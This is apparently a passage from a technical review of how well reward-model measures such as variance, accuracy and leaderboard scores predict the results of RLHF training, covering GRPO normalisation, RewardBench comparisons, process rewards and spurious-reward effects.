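The figure of 0.834 is the highest of five, and the other four are between 0.26 and 0.41. In the last experiment, on-policy accuracy is a better predictor than variance. The average of variance and accuracy predicts best in every experiment, but only by a small margin in the third, where the five trained models had similar variances and there was less to predict.

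### Four public reward models

In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues used four reward models published by others, which is closer to the choice a developer faces. They trained six language models with RLOO on each reward model, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. Each cell gives the gain in true reward after two epochs, with the reward variance in brackets.

| Language model | RM-Gemma-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B |
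|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.108 (0.549) | 0.173 (0.544) | 0.148 (0.528) | 0.176 (0.405) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.094 (0.540) | 0.131 (0.527) | 0.167 (0.518) | 0.140 (0.419) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.274 (0.644) | 0.320 (0.600) | 0.278 (0.562) | 0.280 (0.500) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.243 (0.552) | 0.248 (0.472) | 0.272 (0.453) | 0.248 (0.397) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 (0.336) | 0.097 (0.299) | 0.124 (0.323) | 0.105 (0.261) |
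| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 (0.320) | 0.091 (0.279) | 0.099 (0.301) | 0.096 (0.249) |

RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and produced the largest gain in training reward for every language model. But it produced the lowest true-reward gain of the four reward models for the first four language models, and the second lowest for the two Instruct models. This is probably because it was less accurate. On the language models' own outputs, it ranked 64% to 68% of pairs correctly, compared with 70% to 76% for the other reward models.

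In these experiments, reward variance is almost no help in identifying the best reward model. Its Pearson correlation with the true-reward gain, calculated separately for each language model, ranges from −0.56 to 0.23 and averages −0.13. The corresponding correlation for on-policy accuracy ranges from 0.28 to 0.93 and averages 0.61. Each correlation is based on only four reward models, and RM-Gemma-2B strongly influences all the correlations. The result is still compatible with Theorem 1, which predicts problems when variance is low but does not cover moderate or high values. It suggests that variance is more useful for rejecting a flat reward than for choosing among ordinary ones.

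The best reward model also changed with the language model, as Theorem 3 allows. It was RM-Tulu-V2-8B for Llama-3.2-1B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B for Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B. But the mechanism in the theorem does not explain which reward model was best, since the reward with the highest variance never performed best. Some of the gaps, including all those for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, are within the variation between runs.

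### Selecting outputs instead of training on them

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without training the language model. The language model writes N outputs, and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest. Razin and colleagues prove that no reward model can do better at this than a perfectly accurate one. A perfectly accurate model ranks any N outputs in the same order as the true reward, so it always picks the one with the highest true reward.

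The size of the gaps between rewards does not affect best-of-n sampling. Suppose a model answers correctly 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Best-of-16 finds a correct answer with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 81%. The probability is the same if the reward for a correct answer is only 0.001.

Policy-gradient training with a fixed step size and no drift penalty takes 1,000 times as long on the smaller reward. Adding a penalty makes the problem worse because it also changes which policy is optimal. With the penalty weight of 0.05 that Razin and colleagues used, the optimal policy is correct almost all the time under the full reward but only 10.2% of the time under the smaller one, barely more often than the initial policy.

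The inaccurate reward from Theorem 2 has the opposite strengths. Suppose y⁺ has a starting probability of 1%. Policy-gradient training on this reward makes y⁺ common. With best-of-4, however, none of the four outputs is y⁺ 96% of the time. Best-of-4 then returns the worst of the four, because the reward ranks all outputs other than y⁺ backwards. A learner-agnostic score would have to rank the accurate and inaccurate rewards the same way for both uses.

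### What GRPO's division changes

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes some of the effects of low reward variance. With two outputs per prompt, the size of the reward gap no longer affects the advantages. RLOO gives the two outputs advantages of r₁ − r₂ and r₂ − r₁, whereas GRPO gives the higher-reward output +1 and the other −1, however close the rewards are. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also finds that only the sign of the difference matters at this group size.

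The constructed reward for Pythia-2.8B should therefore no longer be at a disadvantage under GRPO with two outputs. Shrinking the scores on half of the prompts would not change which output scores higher, so the updates would be the same as for the true reward. This assumes that the drift penalty is separate from the reward, as in the standard formula, and that the small constant that software often adds to the denominator is negligible.

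Razin and colleagues did not run this test. Their GRPO experiments, which also appear to use two outputs per prompt, cover only the four public reward models on three of the smaller language models. GRM-Gemma-2-2B was again best for Pythia-1B, and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B fell from first place to last, but the four gains (0.274 to 0.290) were too close to rank reliably.

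RM-Gemma-2B still produced the largest training-reward gain for all three language models. If GRPO ignored the size of the gaps between the reward model's scores, their high variance can't have made the updates larger. The gain may be larger partly because of the unit of measurement, since the same improvement in behaviour adds more reward when scores for outputs to the same prompt are far apart. This would also inflate the correlation of 0.982 between variance and training-reward gain in the main experiment.

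GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which in larger groups weakens the influence of variance without removing it. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, the model is right with probability p, and its only parameter is the log-odds of a right answer. The reward variance and the plain policy gradient then both equal p(1 − p), and in a large group GRPO's gradient is the square root of this. When p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the plain gradient shrinks about 25-fold and GRPO's only fivefold. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the effect as a change of objective, from the success rate p to an arcsine function of it that gives more weight to very hard and very easy prompts. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that omitting the division can shrink advantages nearly threefold in groups of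 8 and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't help when every output in the group earns the same reward. If the probability p of a right answer is 0.001, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain one, and the model learns nothing from the rest. GRPO can therefore correct for small reward gaps between common outputs, as in the squeezed reward of Theorem 2, but not for the rarity of good outputs in Theorem 3.

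Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards is also harmful when small gaps are mostly errors of the reward model, because GRPO then reinforces a meaningless difference as strongly as a real one. Razin and colleagues warn that multiplying all rewards by a constant also amplifies the noise in gradient estimates along with the signal. In their preliminary tests, such scaling did not change the trends.

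There is little direct evidence on whether the division helps. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports training a model with about a billion parameters on school maths problems for 80 steps. A variant without the division, which also normalised for length differently, reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. The difference is no larger than the variation between runs, and all the variants were still improving when training stopped.

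### Raising the variance on purpose

If low reward variance slows training, a developer might try to increase the variance. In *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025) adjust the rewards in each group to maximise their variance while keeping the same mean, range and order, though ties can appear. The solution always gives the top outputs the maximum reward and the bottom outputs the minimum, with at most one block of equal rewards in between.

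For four equally likely outputs with rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the adjusted rewards are 1, 1, 0.2 and 0. The variance more than triples, from 0.0625 to 0.2075. Yang and colleagues report that GRPO trains significantly faster with the adjusted rewards. They suggest that the same effect helps explain the success of simple right-or-wrong rewards, which are already at the two extremes.

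Theorem 1 probably does not explain this speedup, because GRPO divides out the extra variance. In the example, GRPO's advantages change from 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4 to about 0.99, 0.99, −0.77 and −1.21. The strength of the update is the same, but the two middle outputs now affect it much more. The method turns a small gap between 0.6 and 0.5 into a large one, which helps only if the reward model ranked that pair correctly.

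*MMR1* (2025) uses reward variance to choose between prompts rather than between rewards. Its main theorem, which complements that of Razin and colleagues, gives a minimum for the expected improvement from a REINFORCE update that is proportional to the prompt's reward variance. For right-or-wrong rewards, this favours prompts that the model answers correctly about half the time. The improvement is in the training reward, however, so when the reward model is wrong, neither variance nor the theorem shows whether the answers are getting better.

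### Outputs that attract probability too early

Variance can also be high for an unhelpful reason. A policy gradient reinforces an output in proportion to its probability, so a common, mediocre output can gain probability at the expense of a rare, excellent one. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up from the same research group, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that training can then stall near the mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time. Their proof assumes exact gradients and a simple softmax policy with a single prompt.

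Suppose a model gives an excellent output 5% of the time, a mediocre one 45% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. We can compare training on the true reward with training on one that lowers the mediocre output's reward to 0.

| Training reward | Accuracy | Variance | Time to reach a true reward of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 0.087 | about 49 |
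| 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.048 | about 23 |

The true reward has higher accuracy and variance, but training with it takes twice as long. Much of its variance comes from the gap between mediocre and bad outputs, so the model first learns to produce mediocre outputs. The average of accuracy and variance, which was the best predictor in the Pythia experiments, is also higher for the slower reward.

Shang and colleagues classify errors in a reward model by their effect on this process. An error on an output that the starting policy almost never produces is usually harmless. An error that leaves an output's reward below the policy's starting average is also usually harmless, unless that output is among the best. An error that gives a low reward to a common, mediocre output can speed up learning. They use these distinctions to define accuracy measures that count only harmful errors. These measures typically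 predict training results better than ordinary accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

The same analysis applies to partial credit in tasks such as maths and programming. Shang and colleagues find that rewarding partly correct answers can slow training if the model starts out much more likely to produce them than fully correct ones. A designer deciding whether to give partial credit would therefore need to know how often the model being trained already gets the whole answer right.

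## Whether reward-model rankings hold across language models and training methods

Developers can choose a reward model from a public leaderboard, where each one has a single rank regardless of which language model they plan to train or which training method they plan to use. The rank is therefore a learner-agnostic measure, and several groups have tested how well it predicts the results of training.

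### How a leaderboard computes its score

*RewardBench* (2024), the first leaderboard of this kind, uses a dataset of prompts with two outputs each, one better than the other. A reward model gets a prompt right if it gives the better output a higher reward.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by comparing one correct output with three wrong ones. A reward model scores the point only if it gives the correct output the highest reward, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Suppose the correct output gets a reward of 2.0 and the wrong ones get 2.1, 0.5 and −1. The reward model has ranked two of the three pairs correctly, but it scores zero for this prompt.

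The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instructions, maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so each of the 102 prompts in ties counts almost five times as much as each of the 495 in focus. The average can hide differences that matter to a particular user. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score in the published table, 84.1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model used as a judge, scored 79.5. On maths, however, Gemini scored 89.8 and the Skywork model 77.6.

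The ties domain contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of its score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. This is the only place where the size of a reward gap matters, but multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by 0.001 still does not change the score. The low-variance reward that Razin and colleagues constructed for Pythia would therefore get the same score as the true reward they made it from.

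### Tests from 2024

The direct way to check a leaderboard is to train language models on several reward models and compare the trained models. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the training algorithm, the policy's network, the compute and other settings as choices that could also change the result.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested nine reward models on one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama generated 16 outputs for each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. Frick and colleagues paired the highest-scoring output with a random other output, then trained Llama on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred output more likely relative to the rejected one without sampling new outputs during training. Visitors to Chatbot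 Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers.

The nine trained models had ratings between 1172 and 1216, while the untrained Llama had 1178. Four of the nine reward models therefore produced no improvement. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. Scores on Frick and colleagues' benchmark, which uses human votes and answers with checkable correctness, had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the ratings.

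With nine reward models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures and domains against the same nine results, so some of the high correlations probably arose by chance. The negative result for RewardBench is uncertain too, because they chose reward models that already did well on it, and such similar scores make a correlation hard to detect.

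The training method also gave an advantage to scores based on rankings, because the DPO pairs, like best-of-N selection, depend only on the order of the rewards. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that the qualities that make a reward model useful may be different for PPO.

They also found that a reward model's results in its weaker categories predicted the ratings better than its average did. They attribute this to a language model's ability to exploit a weakness in any one domain during training. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites such evidence as a reason to build leaderboards designed to find shortcomings instead of averaging results.

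Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested PPO as well as best-of-N. They trained ten reward models from the same base model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as training rewards, which gave 90 combinations. They measured success as the gain in true reward from optimising a training reward, divided by the gain from optimising the true reward itself. The policy was always Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

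Accuracy on RewardBench's data had a Kendall's τ of 0.66 with this measure for best-of-N and 0.47 for PPO. These correlations are probably higher than a developer should expect, because the ten reward models differed only in label noise, while models on a real leaderboard also differ in base model, training data and size. Even among these ten, models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results.

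Wen and colleagues compared their results with a simple theory in which a reward model's output is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Their equations imply that, at accuracy a, the share of any gain in reward that is also a gain in true reward is

sin²(180° × (a − 0.5))

Under this theory, an accuracy of 60% gives a share of 10%, 75% gives 50%, and 90% gives 90%, and a developer would need to know only the accuracy. The theory did not hold in some of the experiments, where the true reward fell as best-of-N selection became stronger. Independent normal noise can't cause such a fall, so some reward models must have made systematic errors about the outputs they scored highest, and accuracy alone does not reveal such errors.

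*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reported that language models performed better after training with moderately accurate reward models than with the most accurate ones. One possible cause is that the most accurate reward models produced low reward variance, as in the theorems of Razin and colleagues.

### The same reward models under best-of-N and PPO

Malik and colleagues provide the most useful comparison since then, because they used the same reward models both to select outputs and to train a policy. In the selection experiment, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one answer per question. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked.

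That figure depends partly on the choice of language model. Malik and colleagues used the weaker Tulu model because its answers varied more. They also tried stronger models, but so many of those models' 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. The reward models also covered a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

They ran PPO on the same Tulu model with 17 of the reward models. The table gives the range of results in each group. The last two columns are averages over different sets of tests, so they are not comparable. Before training, the Tulu model scored 54.1 on the tests in the last column.

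| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, score near 50 or above | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, low score | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu base, trained only on Skywork's preference data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

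The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selecting answers, but PPO training with them brought little improvement. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy. Two of their reward models, one built on Llama and one on Tulu, had the same training data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. The Llama one scored 5 points higher on the benchmark and 2.6 points higher at selection, yet the policy trained on it finished 5.9 points lower.

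The published scores give a Kendall's τ of about 0.10 between the best-of-16 and PPO rankings of the 17 reward models, so a single score's average τ with the two rankings can be at most about 0.55. The RewardBench 2 score has a τ of 0.65 with the best-of-16 ranking and −0.12 with the PPO ranking, for an average of 0.27. Without the five reward models that have a different base or only Skywork's data, τ between the two rankings rises to 0.42.

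Much of the remaining disagreement could be noise. Two of the Llama-based reward models had identical training settings, but their PPO results differ by 1.3 points. The PPO results for the nine reward models in the first row of the table are all within 1.2 points of one another, so their order means little. Malik and colleagues describe this saturation, in which every reasonably good reward model trains the policy about equally well.

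It is unclear why the Llama-based reward models failed. In a separate test with 977 prompts, Malik and colleagues show that reward models rank the outputs of their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do. But the best-of-16 answers came from the same Tulu model that PPO started from, so the Llama-based reward models could judge its initial outputs well. The failure probably either began as training moved the policy towards outputs it had rarely produced before, or came from the size of the reward gaps, which best-of-16 selection ignores. The performance gap remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the drift penalty from 0.05 to 0.0325. However, their conclusion about lineage rests on three reward models from one other base and on a single policy.

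*R-Align* (2026) describes a similar case with two generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement instead of only producing a number. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored similarly on several benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily when each was used to train Qwen3-8B. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general knowledge, science, code and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy, which fits the finding about lineage, but the two reward models also differ in other ways.

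### Rewards for reasoning

In maths training, a program can often check the final answer, so a learned reward model is useful only if it adds something to a reward that is already correct. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) tested outcome reward models, which score a whole solution, and process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning.

Adding the outcome reward to the success reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 otherwise) gave about the same accuracy as the success reward alone. The paper suggests that the outcome reward adds nothing when the success reward is available. This also explains why the outcome reward is more useful in selection than in training. When a user asks a new question, there is no known answer to check against, so an estimate of whether a solution is right can be very useful. The same estimate is redundant in training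 if the correct answers are known.

The process reward changed the length of solutions and their number of steps, and accuracy was lower than with the success reward alone. The policy added steps that didn't help it reach correct answers. One likely cause is that step rewards add up, so longer solutions get more total reward, as they do with a constant reward per token. Best-of-N is less prone to this problem because it chooses among solutions the policy has already written and doesn't train the policy to write longer ones.

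### Step rewards from a second policy

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes a different kind of process reward, which measures how much a step improves the chance of success for a second policy, called the prover, that takes over after the step. If the prover would solve a problem 30% of the time before a step and 50% of the time after it, the step earns 0.2. An unnecessary step that leaves the prover's chances unchanged earns 0.

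This is the step's advantage under the prover μ. The trained policy π then learns from the effective reward

Q^π(s,a) + α A^μ(s,a)

where α sets the weight of the progress term.

The prover has to differ from the policy. If they were the same, the second term would be α(Q^π − V^π), and since V^π is a baseline, the expected update would be (1 + α) times the ordinary one. A prover that solves the problem after any step, or never solves it, doesn't help either, because all its advantages are 0. So whether a prover gives a useful reward depends on both the problem and the policy being trained.

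Progress rewards are closely related to potential-based shaping. The next state of a text is the old text with the new step added, so without discounting, the prover's advantage for any step before the last is V^μ(s') − V^μ(s), which is a shaping reward with the prover's values as the potential. If REINFORCE summed the progress rewards of all later steps, its expected update would be the same as with the final reward alone. The method avoids this by crediting each step only with its own progress. The same step rewards could therefore help one policy-gradient learner but not another, depending on whether the learner sums them.

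*Rewarding Progress* tests the effective reward in a toy problem, assuming exact values for both of its terms, Q^π and the prover's advantages. After 100 training iterations, pass@N (the chance that at least one of N outputs is correct) rose with N five times as fast for a policy trained on the effective reward as for one trained on Q^π alone. A real process reward model has to estimate the prover's advantages, so its errors would reduce this gain.

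### Scores that take the policy as input

A benchmark could become learner-specific by using outputs from the policy, the language model that the developer wants to train. Wen and colleagues tried this and found no consistent benefit. The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and best-of-N results was 0.64 with the policy's outputs and 0.75 with RewardBench's original outputs. For PPO, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.61, respectively.

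The quality of the outputs in each pair mattered more than which model had written them. The most predictive pairs contrasted a very good output with a middling one for PPO, and a middling output with a poor one for best-of-N. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO moving the policy further, so the reward model must rank very good outputs correctly. The best test pairs therefore depend on the training method as well as the policy. Ranking more outputs per prompt also improved predictions, but with a fixed annotation budget it had no significant advantage for PPO.

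Shang and colleagues change how the benchmark counts errors. Their harm-aware accuracy uses the policy's average reward on the prompt, r̄, and counts a prompt as correct if

highest reward of a wrong output < max { reward of the correct output, r̄ }

Suppose the policy's average reward r̄ is 0.5, the correct output gets 0.3 and the highest-scoring wrong output gets 0.4. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because the wrong output's reward is below r̄. If the wrong output got 0.7, it would be an error under both measures.

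To test this measure, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with RLOO on each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination and ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version's Spearman correlation with the gains exceeded 0.4 in the main experiments, and some correlations were negative. With 13 reward models, correlations of about 0.3 in either direction often arise by chance. Giving more weight to outputs that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently improve the correlations.

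The choice of prompts also affected how well accuracy predicted results. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 data was a much worse predictor than accuracy on examples from the training set. A developer can therefore make a benchmark more relevant by changing its prompts as well as by accounting for the policy.

The formula for harm-aware accuracy gives a reward model a perfect score if the policy's average reward is higher than the reward of every wrong output in the benchmark, even if the reward model ranks those outputs above the correct ones. The measure could therefore stop distinguishing between reward models when the policy is strong and the wrong outputs are poor. Like ordinary accuracy, it also ignores the scale of the rewards.

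Shang and colleagues also tested their warning about partial credit. They gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained it with GRPO. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, while the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two constraints were about equally difficult for the model, both rewards tended to work.

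Starting probabilities alone don't determine which reward works better. In some cases where one constraint was much easier than the other, the model learned both quickly with partial credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward. A model that almost never satisfies both constraints gets hardly any reward from the all-or-nothing version, so a designer has to weigh the risk that partial credit leaves the model satisfying only one constraint against the risk that the all-or-nothing reward is too rare for it to start learning.

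### Random and incorrect rewards

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math, a language model specialised in maths, became substantially more accurate after training on random or incorrect rewards. The result is known as the spurious rewards effect. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such rewards:

- The random reward is 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise, whatever the answer.
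- The inverted reward is 1 for wrong answers and 0 for correct ones.
- The majority-incorrect reward is 1 for answers that match a wrong answer chosen by majority vote among the model's own outputs.

None of the scores discussed so far would predict such gains. The random reward ranks outputs correctly only by chance, and its expected update under RLOO is zero because every output has an average advantage of 0. The inverted reward has the same variance as the true reward, but it reverses the true reward's expected update in plain policy-gradient training.

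One explanation is contamination, where the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* takes this view, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. On this account, training brings out knowledge that was already there, and the same reward would be useless for a model that had not memorised the problems. However, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* treats all questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which would include any that the model had really learned to solve.

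*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes contamination as the cause. It reports that none of the datasets it used for training appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This does not rule out contamination, since the model might still have memorised the test problems. Its own explanation involves the clipping in GRPO. With a random reward, the unclipped updates cancel on average, but clipping can upset this balance. The paper finds that the updates then mainly change the policy's entropy, which is how widely the policy spreads probability over different outputs.

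The same change in entropy can help one model and hurt another. Suppose training makes a model concentrate on its most common answer. A model that answers correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 40% would move towards 100% accuracy, while a model with those percentages reversed would move towards 0%. The reward contains no information in either case, and the result depends entirely on the model's starting policy.

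Both explanations make the gain from random rewards depend on the learner, but this gain alone does not change the ranking of rewards, because a random reward can help a model and still help it less than a correct one. The ranking would reverse only if a random reward beat a correct or mostly correct reward for some model. The effect matters mainly for how developers judge rewards. If accuracy rises after training on a new reward, it might have risen with a random reward too, so a developer needs to run that comparison before crediting the new reward.

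### The case for a single ranking

The RewardBench 2 leaderboard can score an 8-billion-parameter reward model in about 8 minutes, and its results are comparable because it uses the same test for every model. The main experiment by Shang and colleagues required 156 training runs to compare 13 reward models on four language models. A developer could not repeat that for every new reward model, and the policy-aware scores available so far are not predictive enough to replace the training runs.

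Leaderboards can also help people rule out bad reward models. The three low-scoring Tulu-based reward models, which Malik and colleagues had deliberately trained on reversed preferences, produced the three worst PPO results among reward models from the same model line as the policy. The worst lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0. Malik and colleagues therefore describe a good benchmark score as a prerequisite for successful training, but not a guarantee.

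How much a developer loses by choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score depends on how the model is used. Shang and colleagues measure this loss as regret, the share of the best available gain that the developer misses. Among the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues tested, the top scorer was also the best for best-of-16, so its regret there is 0%. For PPO, it raised the policy's score by 0.4 points, while the best reward model raised it by 6.6, a regret of 94%. If the developer considers only the reward models that match the policy's lineage and the training prompts, the top scorer among them has a regret of 14%, and most of that is within the noise.

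Applying this restriction requires knowing only each reward model's base model and training data, and it takes no extra training runs. Malik and colleagues go further and recommend that developers apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. Developers would then use the leaderboard to compare training data and methods.

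Some of the variation between users comes from what they want from a language model, not from how the model learns. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models against the preferences of individual users and claims that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. A personalised benchmark uses a different true reward for each user, but it gives a reward model the same score for a given user whichever language model that user trains.
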